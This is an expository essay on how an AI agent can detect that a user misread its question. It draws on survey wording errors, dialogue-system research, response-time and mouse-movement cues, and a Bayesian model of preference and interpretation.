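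The figures for Roper's second poll come from *New Ajcommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust* (1994), a report by the news agency JTA. Gallup's 33% comes from JTA's *Pollster Disavows Results of Ajcommittee Holocaust Survey* (1994). That report adds that when Gallup asked a more specific question, fewer than 3% said the Holocaust "definitely" or "probably" didn't happen.

The fall from 22% to 1.1% may not be due entirely to the wording. In the more than a year between the surveys, a Holocaust museum opened in Washington and *Schindler's List* reached cinemas, and the second survey found that people knew somewhat more about the Holocaust. Gallup's comparison avoids this problem because both halves answered in the same month. Its two questions weren't quite equivalent, since a person might say they don't doubt that an event happened and still call it possible that it didn't. But a gap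 of 24 points is hard to explain unless many people were confused.

If 1.1% was the true figure all along, about nineteen in twenty of the people Roper counted as open to denial were not open to it. Gallup's two halves suggest a lower share, about three in four. Either way, most of the apparent doubters had probably misunderstood the question. Real doubters were so rare that a modest number of misreadings outnumbered them. The same could happen with the clean-up question. If hardly anyone wants their archive deleted, most of those who say "No" may have misread the question, even if misreading is uncommon.

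According to JTA, the pollsters had concentrated on avoiding wording that would nudge people towards "yes", and they overlooked the double negative. They didn't spot the problem before publication because the answers were consistent with those to the other sixteen questions. The same question produced figures of 5% to 8% in Britain, France and Germany, and the Committee's director later said these figures had given the wording more credence.

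Other survey researchers suspected the question soon after the results came out, but the figure was already circulating. JTA mentions reports that neo-Nazi groups had cited it to encourage their supporters. Burns Roper, the company's chairman, admitted that the result had "served to misinform the public". The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll* says the public waited 14 months for a proper correction, and blames the Committee for resisting one. The Committee's director said the Committee had wanted to test the question again first.

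The correction didn't reach everyone. In September 1994 the historians' magazine printed a letter that still relied on the 22% figure, prompting Hagopian to write. The National Library of Israel's catalogue entry for the original report, *What do Americans know about the Holocaust?* by Golub and Cohen, describes sizeable minorities of Americans as "open to the idea that the Holocaust did not happen".

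Roper could correct the percentage by asking a new sample a better question, but that didn't show which of the people who said "possible" in 1992 had meant it. A company that found a confusing question in its agent's logs would have the same problem, because it would need to know what each user had meant to work out whose files the agent had deleted by mistake.

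## Clues in what the user says

A company trying to work out what each user meant could start with the wording of their reply. A reply that says more than "yes" or "no" may fit one reading of the question much better than another, and an agent can check for this before it acts.

### Working back from the reply to the question

The agent first works out which answers its question allows and what each would mean, then compares the user's reply with them. If the reply fits badly, the agent looks for another question that the reply would answer well. It then checks whether the rest of the conversation suggests that the user understood the question that way.

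The agent can also list the reasons people might give for each answer to the clean-up question, where "yes" keeps the archived projects. Someone who says "yes" might add that they still need the projects, and someone who says "no" might add that the projects are out of date or that copies exist elsewhere. The agent should make this list before the reply arrives, because it is too easy to rationalize a reply after seeing it.

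"No, I still need them" combines a "no" with a reason for saying "yes", which makes sense if the user took "exclude" to mean "clear out". The user may also have skipped over "exclude" and answered as if the question were roughly "Can I delete the archived projects?" The user wants to keep the projects either way, so the agent doesn't have to decide which misreading occurred.

The agent should infer a misunderstanding only if the reply answers an alternative question well and the agent's original words could also mean that question. The reply would also make sense as an answer to "Shall I cancel your piano lessons?", but nobody could take the agent's words to mean that. Without the second requirement, the agent could explain away any odd answer as a misunderstanding.

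The rest of the conversation may support the new reading or count against it. If the user has mentioned going back to one of the projects in March, they probably do want to keep the archive. If they have asked the agent to remove everything more than a year old, "them" may refer to something else. If the agent had also asked earlier "Should I exclude the log files?" and the user had said "Yes, they're junk", taking "exclude" to mean "clear out" would explain both replies, and the agent should check whether it kept log files that the user wanted gone.

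A bare "No" has nothing wrong with its form, so only the rest of the conversation can raise a doubt about it.

### Two early programs that used expectations

McRoy and Hirst wrote a program that reasons in much this way about speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as asking for information or offering to tell some news. The program encodes the reply each act normally gets. It flags a possible misunderstanding by the other speaker if its own earlier turn could be taken as a different act with similar wording, and the reply is what one would expect after that act.

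In one simulation, two copies of the program talk to each other. One asks "When is the dinner for Alfred?" because it doesn't know. The other takes this for a test question and offers a guess: "Is it at seven-thirty?" The first copy wasn't expecting a question in reply. It infers that its own question could have been a test, since a tentative guess is a normal response to one, and says "No, I'm asking you". The second copy then changes its answer to "Oh, I don't know".

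Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would explain it. The program ranks the possible explanations and infers a misunderstanding only when it can't find an ordinary one, which prevents needless false alarms.

The program can detect its own misunderstandings as well as the other speaker's. In another example, a mother asks Russ, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" He thinks she is about to tell him and says "Who?" When she replies "I don't know", he realises that she was asking, and tells her who will probably be there. The Alfred example is the relevant one for an agent whose question has been misread.

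However, McRoy and Hirst's account covers only mistakes about which act a speaker is performing. An agent would also need to consider alternative meanings of words such as "exclude". The simulations also didn't measure how accurately the program chooses between interpretations. When a sentence could be more than one act, a person approved or rejected the program's choice.

DIALOGOS, the Italian railway system described earlier, used expectations with real callers. After asking "To Arona. What is your point of departure?", it expected seven kinds of reply besides a plain yes or no, including a departure city, a denial that the caller wanted Arona, and a new destination. When the caller said "I said that I was going to Roma", the system recognised a new destination, treated it as a correction and revised its interpretation of the caller's earlier turn. This was useful because, as Danieli notes,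 Italian callers very often corrected the system by repeating themselves more loudly, without saying "no".

In these calls, the system misunderstood the caller. An agent can also check whether a user has misunderstood its question by listing the replies it expects and noticing when it gets a different one.

An expected reply doesn't prove that the user and the system have understood each other, though. In another call, DIALOGOS misrecognized the caller's departure point as Pisa airport. It said "From Pisa Aeroporto. Where are you going to?" and the caller answered "To Firenze" without correcting the airport. The mistake became clear only when the system read both places back.

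Danieli reports that callers got all the information they needed in 84% of 923 calls. There is no figure for the same system without expectations, so we can't tell how much the expectations contributed. They may also work better for railway enquiries than for a coding agent, because a caller asking about trains has only a few things to say. The simulated users in Li and colleagues' browser tests often added details that the task didn't mention, and an agent that treated every unexpected detail as a sign of misunderstanding would rarely start the task.

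### What to look for

More specific clues can help an agent decide which replies deserve a second look:

| Clue | Question and reply | What the reply would answer | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong kind of answer | "How much wider should the image be?" "1,200 pixels" | "How wide should the image be?" | The user does want 1,200 pixels added |
| A reason that contradicts the choice | "Should I exclude the archived projects?" "No, I still need them" | "Should I clear out the archived projects?" | The user typed "no" by mistake |
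| Circumstances in place of an answer | "Is the old database still in use?" "Accounts look at it every April" | "Who uses the old database?" | The user isn't sure whether that counts as "in use" |
| Conflict with an earlier statement | "Should I exclude the client folder?" "No", from a user who said they need it until March | "Should I clear out the client folder?" | The user has changed their mind |
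| An objection to the question | "Should I exclude the tax records?" "Why would you get rid of those?" | "Should I clear out the tax records?" | The question really was a bad one |

Reasons are useful because they show what the user thought they were choosing. Behr et al. describe a survey method called "category-selection probing", in which researchers ask people why they picked an answer to see how they interpreted the question. But a reason can still leave the user's meaning unclear. "No, they're from 2019" could come from someone who thinks the projects are too old to keep or someone who thinks they are worth keeping as a record.

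A user who describes their circumstances instead of answering yes or no may have understood the question but not know what the agent would count as a yes. The agent can often answer its own question from the description. For example, it might ask whether a database is in use and be told that the accounts team looks at it every April. If by "in use" the agent meant that someone had opened the database in the past year, the answer is yes. If the user had just said "no", the agent wouldn't have learned about the April visits.

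### Physics students who answered a different question

Jordan and colleagues examined 448 typed dialogues between students and Cordillera, a computer tutor for physics. A person behind the scenes classified the students' replies, so errors in automatic language processing don't explain the results.

In one dialogue, the tutor asked how much greater a car's kinetic energy would be if its speed were four times greater. The tutor wanted a ratio, sixteen times, but the student replied "The new KEO would be 15,984,720 J", which answers the question "What would the new kinetic energy be?" The tutor said "I disagree with you" and explained the formula. It could instead have divided the student's number by the original energy. If the result was sixteen, the student knew the physics and had misread the question.

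In 21% of all replies, students attempted an answer but gave one the developers hadn't anticipated. In another 12%, they made no attempt, for instance by saying "I don't know". Students also gave unexpected answers when they didn't know the physics, so the 21% doesn't measure how often they misread the question. But Jordan and colleagues concluded that some students knew the material and had misunderstood the question, based on what they answered and how they had done before. Some students said so themselves once the tutor told them the expected answer.

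A few bad questions couldn't explain the physics students' unexpected answers, since many other students responded to the same questions in the expected way. Removing questions with a bad record might have helped in the product searches described earlier, but it wouldn't have helped the physics students much.

When a student gave an unexpected answer, the tutor told them the right one. This seems to have worked poorly for students whose first answer was wrong in a way the developers hadn't foreseen. On one physics topic, these students showed no reliable improvement on later attempts, while students who made an anticipated mistake did improve. The result was similar on a second topic, and the other five topics had no anticipated mistakes to compare.

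We would expect this if some of the students needed an explanation of the question and not of the physics. But students who made an anticipated mistake got an explanation written for that mistake, while the others just heard the correct answer. The more specific explanation may account for some or all of the difference.

Jordan and colleagues also tried to sort unexpected replies automatically, using spoken dialogues from a second physics tutor, ITSPOKE. Their classifier used the wording of the tutor's question, how far the student's words differed from the expected answer, and features of the student's speech. It was right 50% of the time, compared with 37.6% for always guessing the most common category. Using only the question's wording, it was right 43% of the time.

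These results are weak. The categories, such as "wrong" and "vague", describe the problem with an answer but not why the student gave it, so even a perfect classifier of this kind would not have distinguished misread questions from gaps in the student's knowledge.

### Conflicts with what the user said earlier

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) tested whether language models notice when a user's latest message doesn't fit with earlier ones. In its example, a user asks for help planning a trip with his wife and children, then requests a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show without saying that the children are no longer coming.

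Sixteen models replied to 60 conversations with a hidden conflict of this kind. They pointed out the conflict 19.79% of the time on average, and the best model did so 31.67% of the time. In a second test, which added 40 conversations without a hidden conflict, the models had to classify the last message as normal, an open change of plan or a hidden conflict. They caught 25% of the hidden conflicts on average, and the best model caught 53.33%.

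Asking directly didn't help every model. In its replies, GPT-5.5 pointed out 30% of the conflicts, but it identified only 11.67% when asked to classify them. Training appears to help more. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 2,487 mostly synthetic examples, and it did better on their full benchmark than much larger general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

The messages in this test were new requests, not answers to a model's question. An agent that has just asked about the client folder knows which subject to look for in the earlier conversation, so its search is easier. But it also has to notice that a single "No" conflicts with something the user said half an hour ago, which may be harder than spotting a jazz show on a family holiday.

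When a user's statements conflict, the agent can't tell from the conflict alone which one to believe. The user may have misread the question, changed their mind, or been wrong the first time. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) instructs a language-model interviewer to treat a contradiction as a good opportunity to gently ask for clarification.

### Users who object and users who don't

Users sometimes object to a question, and their objection can show how they read it. Liu, Sloan and colleagues (2014) trained a program to recognise from people's answers that a system had asked them a bad question (*Detecting Inappropriate Clarification Requests in Spoken Dialogue Systems*). They were looking for faults in the question itself, such as asking someone to spell a "name" that isn't one. A misread question may have nothing wrong with it, but in both cases the system has to detect the problem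 from the reply.

In one experiment, 17 people read sentences aloud to a simulated speech system, which then asked about a word it had supposedly missed. The researchers had prepared both sensible and faulty questions. For example, after someone read a sentence containing "dole out punishment", the system said it thought the phrase was a name and asked how to spell it. The person replied, "It is not a name, it is a phrase, dole out punishment."

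The researchers collected 1,938 answers, 714 to sensible questions and 1,224 to faulty ones. The program correctly classified the question as sensible or faulty in 88.5% of cases. Labeling every question faulty would have been correct in 63.2% of cases, and using only the type of question in 73.7%. Words such as "name" and "neither" were especially informative because people used them when correcting the system.

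This result may overstate how well the program works. Nearly two thirds of the questions were faulty, a much higher share than any usable system would produce. Also, eight or nine people answered each question on average, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether they kept answers to the same question from appearing in both the training and the test data. The program may therefore have learned to recognise some of the questions.

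The program missed faulty questions when people didn't object to them. In one case, the system had misheard "hyperbaric" and asked for another word for "perbaric". The person ignored the request and gave the information the system needed, "Hyperbaric chamber". The program couldn't distinguish answers like this from answers to sensible questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that such answers also led it to flag sensible questions as faulty, because it learned to associate normal answers with faulty questions.

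Cooperative users can also hide a misreading. A user who finds an agent's question strange may guess what the agent meant and answer that. If the guess is wrong, the agent won't know there was a problem, even though the user noticed one. Users may be particularly likely to keep quiet with software. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* cites research by Corti and Gillespie (2016) in which people were less likely to start repairing a misunderstanding when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent.

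### Using language models to recover the question

The early programs needed hand-written lists of expected replies. A language model can compare a reply with a question directly. Researchers have recently tested the related skills of judging whether a reply answers the question and working out which question a text answers.

SemEval-2026 Task 6, a public competition, used 3,756 questions and answers from White House interviews. Programs had to classify each answer as a clear reply, a clear refusal or something in between. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that the best of 41 entries scored 0.89 out of 1 and the median entry scored 0.72. In a harder version, programs had to choose from nine more specific labels, such as "dodging" or "partial answer". The language models in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) scored 0.80 on the three broad categories but 0.59 on the nine labels.

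Human annotators also found the specific labels difficult. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that their agreement was 0.64 for the broad categories and 0.48 for the specific labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

A politician who dodges a question has usually understood it. The nine labels listed in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) include claiming ignorance and asking for clarification, but none covers misunderstanding the question. The student's answer in joules might count as a dodge, and the bare "No" to the clean-up question would count as a clear reply. A program trained on these labels could help an agent notice that a reply doesn't fit, but it wouldn't help the agent work out what the user thought the question was.

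Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested the ability to identify which question a text answers. They had 55 people write a total of 335 short texts, each answering a question the writer had chosen. For each text, the writer also made up two other questions it might seem to answer. For one text, the true question was "Why do people get upset?" and one of the false ones was why it is hard to stay calm when things go wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 at picking the true question from the three, compared with 0.60 for human raters. Guessing would score about 0.33.

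The texts were mostly around 80 words long, while the reply "No, I still need them" has five. An agent has less text to work from, but its problem is simpler because it knows what it asked and needs to consider only a few ways the user could have read it. Those readings may also be easier to tell apart than two questions about losing one's temper. None of the 2025 and 2026 work examined here tests whether models can infer from a reply this short which question the user thought they were answering.

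The set-up could be adapted for an agent. A second model would see the user's reply and a list of possible questions, and pick the question the reply answers best, without being told which one the agent meant. The list should include a "can't tell" option, since a model that has to choose will match even a bare "No" to some question.

The agent shouldn't rely on the second model's stated confidence. When Creanga and Dinu asked an earlier Gemini model to write the question, it always reported more than 80% confidence, and this was only weakly related to how close its question was to the correct one. The second model should also see the user's exact words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.76 to 0.71 when it worked from a summary, and a summary of "No, I still need them" might well be "user declined".

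## Clues in how the user answers

A bare "No" has no wording to examine, but a delay before it could be a clue. A user who spent half a minute moving the cursor between two buttons may have had trouble with the word "exclude" in the question.

Whether hesitation reveals a misunderstanding depends on what the user noticed. A user who wavers between reading "exclude" as "leave out" and as "clear out" has a reason to pause, but one who simply assumes it means "clear out" will probably answer as quickly as a user who understood. So we expect hesitation to reveal non-understanding better than misreading, though it might still reveal a misreading that began with some doubt. For example, a user asked whether an old database is "in use" may wonder whether one visit a year counts, and take a moment longer to settle on the wrong answer.

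### Pauses and "um" in interviews

Schober and Bloom tested this in 2004 with recordings of 42 telephone interviews. In half of them the interviewer kept strictly to a script, and in the rest the interviewer could explain the questions. People answered from fictional scenarios, so the researchers knew the right answers. For a question about furniture, a person might be looking at a receipt for an end table or for the ambiguous floor lamp mentioned earlier.

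The analysis looked at the first thing people said after each question. Conrad and Schober report that it left out cases where people asked for an explanation. When the scenario was awkward, like the floor lamp, people were more likely to pause longer, say "um" or "uh", correct themselves, or describe their circumstances instead of answering. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) report in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* that pauses and fillers were the most predictive of these cues. Certain combinations of cues also pointed to the awkward scenarios, though often only in the scripted interviews.

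The cues showed that a person was dealing with an awkward scenario, not that they had misread the question. The two probably often went together, since in a later experiment with the same kind of scenarios, people who got no explanation answered only 28% of the awkward ones correctly.

Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2012), in *Disfluencies and Gaze Aversion in Unreliable Responses to Survey Questions*, asked people about their own lives and opinions instead of fictional scenarios. They interviewed 42 Dutch students by telephone or face to face, on topics such as part-time jobs and asylum seekers. Afterwards the students answered most of the questions again on paper, with definitions. This let the researchers compare answers that students changed on the spot with answers they changed only after reading the definitions.

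| | Changed before the next question | Changed after reading the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a pause, "um" or self-correction | 9.8% | 32.1% |
| Fluent answers | 2.1% | 21.9% |
| Answers given while looking away | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| Answers given without looking away | 4.3% | 27.3% |

The right-hand column covers only exchanges in which the interviewer had explained nothing. The figures for looking away come from the face-to-face interviews.

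Students who changed an answer on the spot had noticed a problem, sometimes because the interviewer explained something, while those who changed it only after reading a definition probably had not. Hesitant answers were nearly five times as likely as fluent ones to change on the spot, but only about one and a half times as likely to change after the definitions. Looking away predicted changes on the spot but not changes after the definitions. We would expect this if hesitation and looking away reveal the doubts people feel rather than the mistakes they make. However, the gaze results come from about twenty students, and some answers would have changed if the question had been asked again without definitions.

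The students hesitated in roughly half of all exchanges. Suppose an agent got 100 answers like theirs and queried the 50 hesitant ones. About 16 of those answers would change once the user saw a definition, and the other 34 queries would be unnecessary. The agent would also accept about 11 fluent answers that a definition would have changed.

People also hesitate for reasons unrelated to understanding. Kendrick and Holler (2017) recorded conversations between people wearing eye-tracking glasses. The speakers usually looked away when they gave the less welcome answer to a yes/no question, such as turning down a request. A user might similarly be slow to say "no" to an agent's suggestion just because they don't like refusing.

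People may also show less hesitation when no one will respond to it. The Dutch students hesitated in 55% of exchanges when the interviewer was allowed to explain things and in 44% when she wasn't. They also looked away more often when she could explain. If this carries over to software, users may stop showing their doubts to an agent that never reacts to them.

### Answers that come too quickly or too slowly

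A very fast answer might be a sign that a user has confidently misread the question. Conrad and Schober describe a 2005 experiment by Ehlen in which people answered survey questions by telephone, again from fictional scenarios. They believed they were talking to a computer, but an experimenter was playing them recordings. The delay before they spoke was the best sign that they needed an explanation. Explanations helped people who answered very quickly or very slowly more than they helped people in between.

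*Modeling Speech Disfluency to Predict Conceptual Misalignment in Speech Survey Interfaces* (2005) uses the term "Goldilocks range" for answer delays that are neither suspiciously short nor suspiciously long, and reports that the range differed for younger and older speakers. When the system used the delay to decide when to explain, people answered as accurately as when it explained every time. Timing could therefore spare users some unnecessary explanations. But the researchers calculated the range from answers they could mark right or wrong, which the developer of a coding agent doesn't have. A normal delay for a six-word question about log files may also be suspiciously short for a long question about backups.

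The product searches described earlier give a less encouraging picture. Zou and colleagues timed every answer:

| Answer | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.59 seconds | 4.65 seconds |
| Wrong | 7.12 seconds | 5.06 seconds |
| "Not sure" | 10.81 seconds | 8.20 seconds |

Wrong answers took about half a second longer than correct ones, too small a gap to be of much use for judging a single answer. "Not sure" answers took about four seconds longer. Response time tracked people's uncertainty much more closely than their errors. The "Not sure" button may have contributed to this by giving doubtful people another option. Those who still chose "Yes" or "No" and got it wrong may have felt as confident as those who got it right.

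The share of wrong answers fell as people took longer, so a rule that treated slow answers as suspect would have flagged the answers more likely to be right. This trend rests on few slow answers, since 86.5% of all answers came within the first 12 seconds. The times are also noisy, because people were presumably looking at the product pictures while answering.

### Mouse movements

A user who takes a long time to answer may be rereading the question or talking on the phone, and the delay alone doesn't show which. Survey researchers have therefore looked at what people do with the mouse while they answer.

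In a laboratory study, Horwitz, Kreuter and Conrad (2017, *Using mouse movements to predict web survey response difficulty*) classified mouse movements by hand, including resting the cursor on the question for two seconds or more and going back and forth between parts of the page. They found that some movements were "highly predictive of difficulty" and added considerably to the information from response times.

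The results were weaker in an ordinary online survey. Fernández-Fontelo, Kieslich and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Question Difficulty in Web Surveys*, analysed a German employment survey in which three questions each had an easy and a hard version, assigned at random. They trained programs to predict from a person's mouse movements which version that person had seen. Each question had usable answers from about 500 to 550 people, and guessing would be right half the time.

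| Question | What made the hard version hard | Accuracy with all mouse measures | Accuracy with response time only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of employment | Long, complicated wording of the options | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| Position in the company | Options in a jumbled order | 59.1% | 55.7% |
| Level of schooling | Options in a jumbled order | 58.9% | 56.4% |

The employment question is the most relevant here because its hard version was difficult to understand, not just difficult to search through. On this question, using mouse movements as well as response time improved detection by only about one percentage point. The best program correctly flagged 74% of the people who had seen the complicated wording, but also wrongly flagged 44% of those who had seen the simple wording.

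The programs were more accurate when they compared each person's mouse movements with that person's usual movements. Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues used eight other questions to establish this baseline, which raised accuracy on the employment question from 61.0% to 65.9%. An agent that asks a user only two questions would have little data for such a comparison.

Even a perfect program of this kind would only detect that a question was badly designed, not that someone had misread it. A person could struggle through the complicated options and choose correctly, or skim them and choose wrongly without any sign of difficulty. Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues suggest that some people may not have found the hard versions hard, which would help explain the low accuracy.

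Researchers have mostly used such data after a survey ends, to find questions that need rewriting, as *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load in Web-Based Question Answering* (2026) points out. A company could do the same with a question its agent asks thousands of people, but not with one the agent writes for a single user and never asks again.

### What reaches the model

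A model can only use these signals if the software around it passes them on. Anthropic documents a tool called AskUserQuestion that lets its model Claude ask a user up to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options. Claude writes the questions and options. The developer's program displays them, collects the user's choices, and returns the text of each question with the label of the chosen option.

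If the options for the clean-up question are "Yes" and "No" and the user picks "No", Claude receives only that answer. The documented format has no field for how long the user took, whether they selected "Yes" first, or where they moved the cursor. It allows free text, but the developer has to add an "Other" choice or let users dismiss the question and type a reply. Otherwise, a user can't say "No, I still need them", and the agent loses clues from wording as well as timing.

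Claude can also ask for permission before it does something like deleting a file. The documentation's sample code for this treats any answer other than "y" as a refusal. That is a safe default, but it would also treat a puzzled "which file?" as a "no".

The developer's program could measure the time between displaying the question and receiving the answer. If the answer came unusually quickly or slowly, the program could ask the user to confirm it before passing it on, so Claude would never need to see the timing. Slow answers would be hard to interpret, however, because the tool can wait indefinitely. A user who took forty minutes to answer may just have gone to lunch.

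A free-text reply in a chat window hides hesitation that would be audible in speech. A user can type "Yes", delete it, think again and send "No", and the model will normally see only the "No".

### What richer signals would cost

Recording how people answer means watching them more closely than most would expect. Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues describe mouse tracking as unobtrusive and suggest that researchers consider collecting it by default, but the main privacy objection is that people don't notice it. In their survey, the web page sent cursor data to the server every ten seconds. Their programs also used each person's age and gender, and Ehlen's system used separate ranges for younger and older speakers. A company that copied these methods would need to collect or guess personal details to interpret a pause, and to keep a record of each user's habits for comparison.

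The extra accuracy may not justify this. Hubbard and colleagues studied telephone interviewers who could explain questions whenever they thought it necessary. Interviewers who were worse at reading nonverbal cues more often gave a definition before the respondent had said anything, but the quality of the answers didn't suffer. As in Ehlen's experiment, reading the cues mainly saved time, and it would save little for an agent that can explain its question in half a sentence.

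Horwitz (2013), in *Classifying Mouse Movements and Providing Help in Web Surveys*, notes that offering help to people who take a long time has improved accuracy, but that some of them dislike help they didn't ask for.

These interruptions would not affect all users equally. Mouse measures don't work for someone who uses a touchscreen or only a keyboard, and Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues had to exclude the 27% of respondents who didn't report using a mouse. Programmers who work with a coding agent in a text terminal may never touch the mouse while answering.

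Spoken cues would be least reliable for people who stutter. The Dutch study counted pauses, repairs and restarts as signs of trouble, and these are common in stuttered speech whether or not the speaker has understood the question. A system with one threshold for everyone would query many of their answers even when they had understood the question. Schober and colleagues note that an "um" from someone who rarely says it should be far more informative than one from someone who says it all the time. Comparing each person's speech with how they usually talk would therefore help, but the system would have to listen to them for a while first.

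Pauses are harder to interpret in second-language speakers, who may be looking for a word or may not understand one in the question, such as "exclude". If the system treats every pause as a sign of trouble, it will keep interrupting people who understood, but if it treats these speakers' pauses as normal, it may miss some of the users who most need an explanation.

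## Working out the preference and the reading together

An added reason or a long pause changes the odds that a user misread the question, but doesn't settle the matter. The agent also needs to consider how common misreadings are and what users in this position usually want. It can combine all of this by treating two things as unknown, the user's preference and the user's reading of the question, and working out which combinations would have produced the answer. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

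P(preference, reading | answer) ∝ P(preference) × P(reading) × P(answer | preference, reading)

The left side is the probability of a particular preference and reading, given the answer. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent calculates the right side for every combination, then divides each result by the total of all the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying P(preference) by P(reading) assumes that what people want doesn't affect how they read the question.

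### The archived projects in numbers

Suppose 80% of users want to keep their archived projects and 20% want them deleted. Suppose also that 10% of users take "exclude" to mean "clear out". These are illustrative figures. If nobody guesses or makes a slip, each combination leads to one answer:

| What the user wants | How they read "exclude" | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | "leave out" | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | "Yes" |
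| Keep | "clear out" | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | "No" |
| Delete | "leave out" | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 | "No" |
| Delete | "clear out" | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 | "Yes" |

The probability of a "No" is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, and misreadings account for 0.08 of it. The chance that a user who says "No" has misread the question is therefore 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. This is much higher than the one in ten users who misread the question overall, because few users want their projects deleted. For a user who says "Yes", the chance of a misreading is only 3%.

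Now suppose the user says "No, I still need them". Perhaps 30% of people who want to keep the projects would add those words, compared with 1% of people who want them deleted (who might be thinking of some other files). The two explanations now have probabilities of 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024 and 0.18 × 0.01 = 0.0018, so the chance of a misreading rises to about 93%. Only the ratio of 30 to 1 matters, so the result would be the same if 3% of the first group and 0.1% of the second added the words.

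The absence of a reason is also evidence, though weaker. If the user could have typed more and didn't, the chance of a misreading falls from 31% to 24%, because people who want to keep the projects would sometimes have explained why. If the user could only click a button, the chance stays at 31%.

The agent can add other explanations in the same way. Suppose 1% of users type the opposite of what they mean. After "No, I still need them", there is a 94% chance that the user wants to keep the projects but only an 86% chance that they misread the question.

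### How much the starting figures matter

The 31% depends heavily on the assumptions. This table shows the chance that a user who says just "No" wants to keep the projects:

| Share of users who misread "exclude" | 50% want to keep | 80% want to keep | 95% want to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 68% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 83% |

A "No" is more likely to come from a misreading than from a real wish to delete if more users misread the question than want the deletion.

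Evidence from the user's wording makes the result depend less on the starting figures. If half of users want to keep their projects and 10% misread the question, there is only a 10% chance that a user who answers "No" wants to keep them. If the user adds "I still need them", the chance rises to 77%.

A company could estimate what users want from their past behavior, such as how often they restore old projects. The misreading rate is harder to estimate. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides one recent figure from a test of Socrates, a tool that works out which program a user wants by asking multiple-choice questions. Eighteen computer science students were given tasks with known right answers, and they answered 88.5% of the questions correctly. The other 11.5% includes every kind of mistake, not only misreadings. Barnaby and colleagues didn't try to explain these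 errors, partly because a wrong selection doesn't show the person's reasoning.

Socrates makes no allowance for wrong answers. After each answer it discards every program that doesn't fit, and the proof that it finds the right program assumes that all the answers are correct. If errors were independent, nearly four in ten sets of four answers would contain at least one wrong answer at the students' error rate. An agent that sets the chance of misreading to zero has the same weakness. After the user says "No", it assigns zero probability to the user wanting to keep the projects. "I still need them" can't raise that probability, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

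The agent also needs a list of possible readings before it can give them probabilities. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a language model to list the meanings a user's request could have, with an answer for each. An agent could do the same with its own question before sending it, though it would still need to estimate how common each reading is.

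### Opposite wishes behind the same answer

A bare "No" fits two opposite wishes equally well, and only the starting figures favour one over the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is very general. They model a person as a reward function, which scores everything the person might do and so represents what they want, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. If one pair of reward function and planner explains it, so does the pair with both reversed, in which the person wants the opposite and consistently acts against their own wishes.

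More observation doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the two explanations still fit equally well. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both components makes the description hardly any longer. They conclude that the observer needs some assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, which it can't get from behaviour alone.

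A user who reversed the meaning of every question would give the same answers as a user who understood every question but had the opposite wishes. Even "I still need them" is useful only if the agent assumes that the user means what other people mean by "need". That assumption is safe, but it doesn't come from the user's answer.

The agent's problem is easier than the general one, because it only has to consider a few plausible readings of one question. Researchers can also measure how often people misread a word by asking about material with known right answers, as they did in the product searches. Such studies assume that participants are trying to answer correctly, which few people would dispute.

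### Asking again

Suppose the agent repeats "Should I exclude the archived projects?" and the user says "No" again. If the user reads "exclude" the same way each time, the second "No" is certain under both explanations, so the chance of a misreading stays at 31%, even after ten repetitions.

The same concern arises when people label examples to train a machine-learning system. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) assumes that someone who has mislabelled an example will probably mislabel it again, so its method collects labels for similar examples instead.

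The agent could instead ask, "Do you want to keep the archived projects?" Suppose 2% of users misread this version, whether or not they misread the first. If the user says yes, the two explanations have probabilities of 0.08 × 0.98 = 0.0784 and 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.0036. The chance that the user wants to keep the projects and misread the first question rises from 31% to about 96%. If the user says no, it falls to about 1%.

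Someone who misread the first question may be more likely to misread the second, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Suppose such users misread the second question 20% of the time. If the user answers in favour of keeping the projects, the chance that they want to keep them hardly changes, at 95%. But if they answer in favour of deletion, there is still an 8% chance that they want to keep them. An agent that assumed the two errors were independent would therefore be overconfident when it was about to delete the projects.

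### When the user has different options in mind

The calculation can also go wrong if the agent is mistaken about what the user was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper one with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

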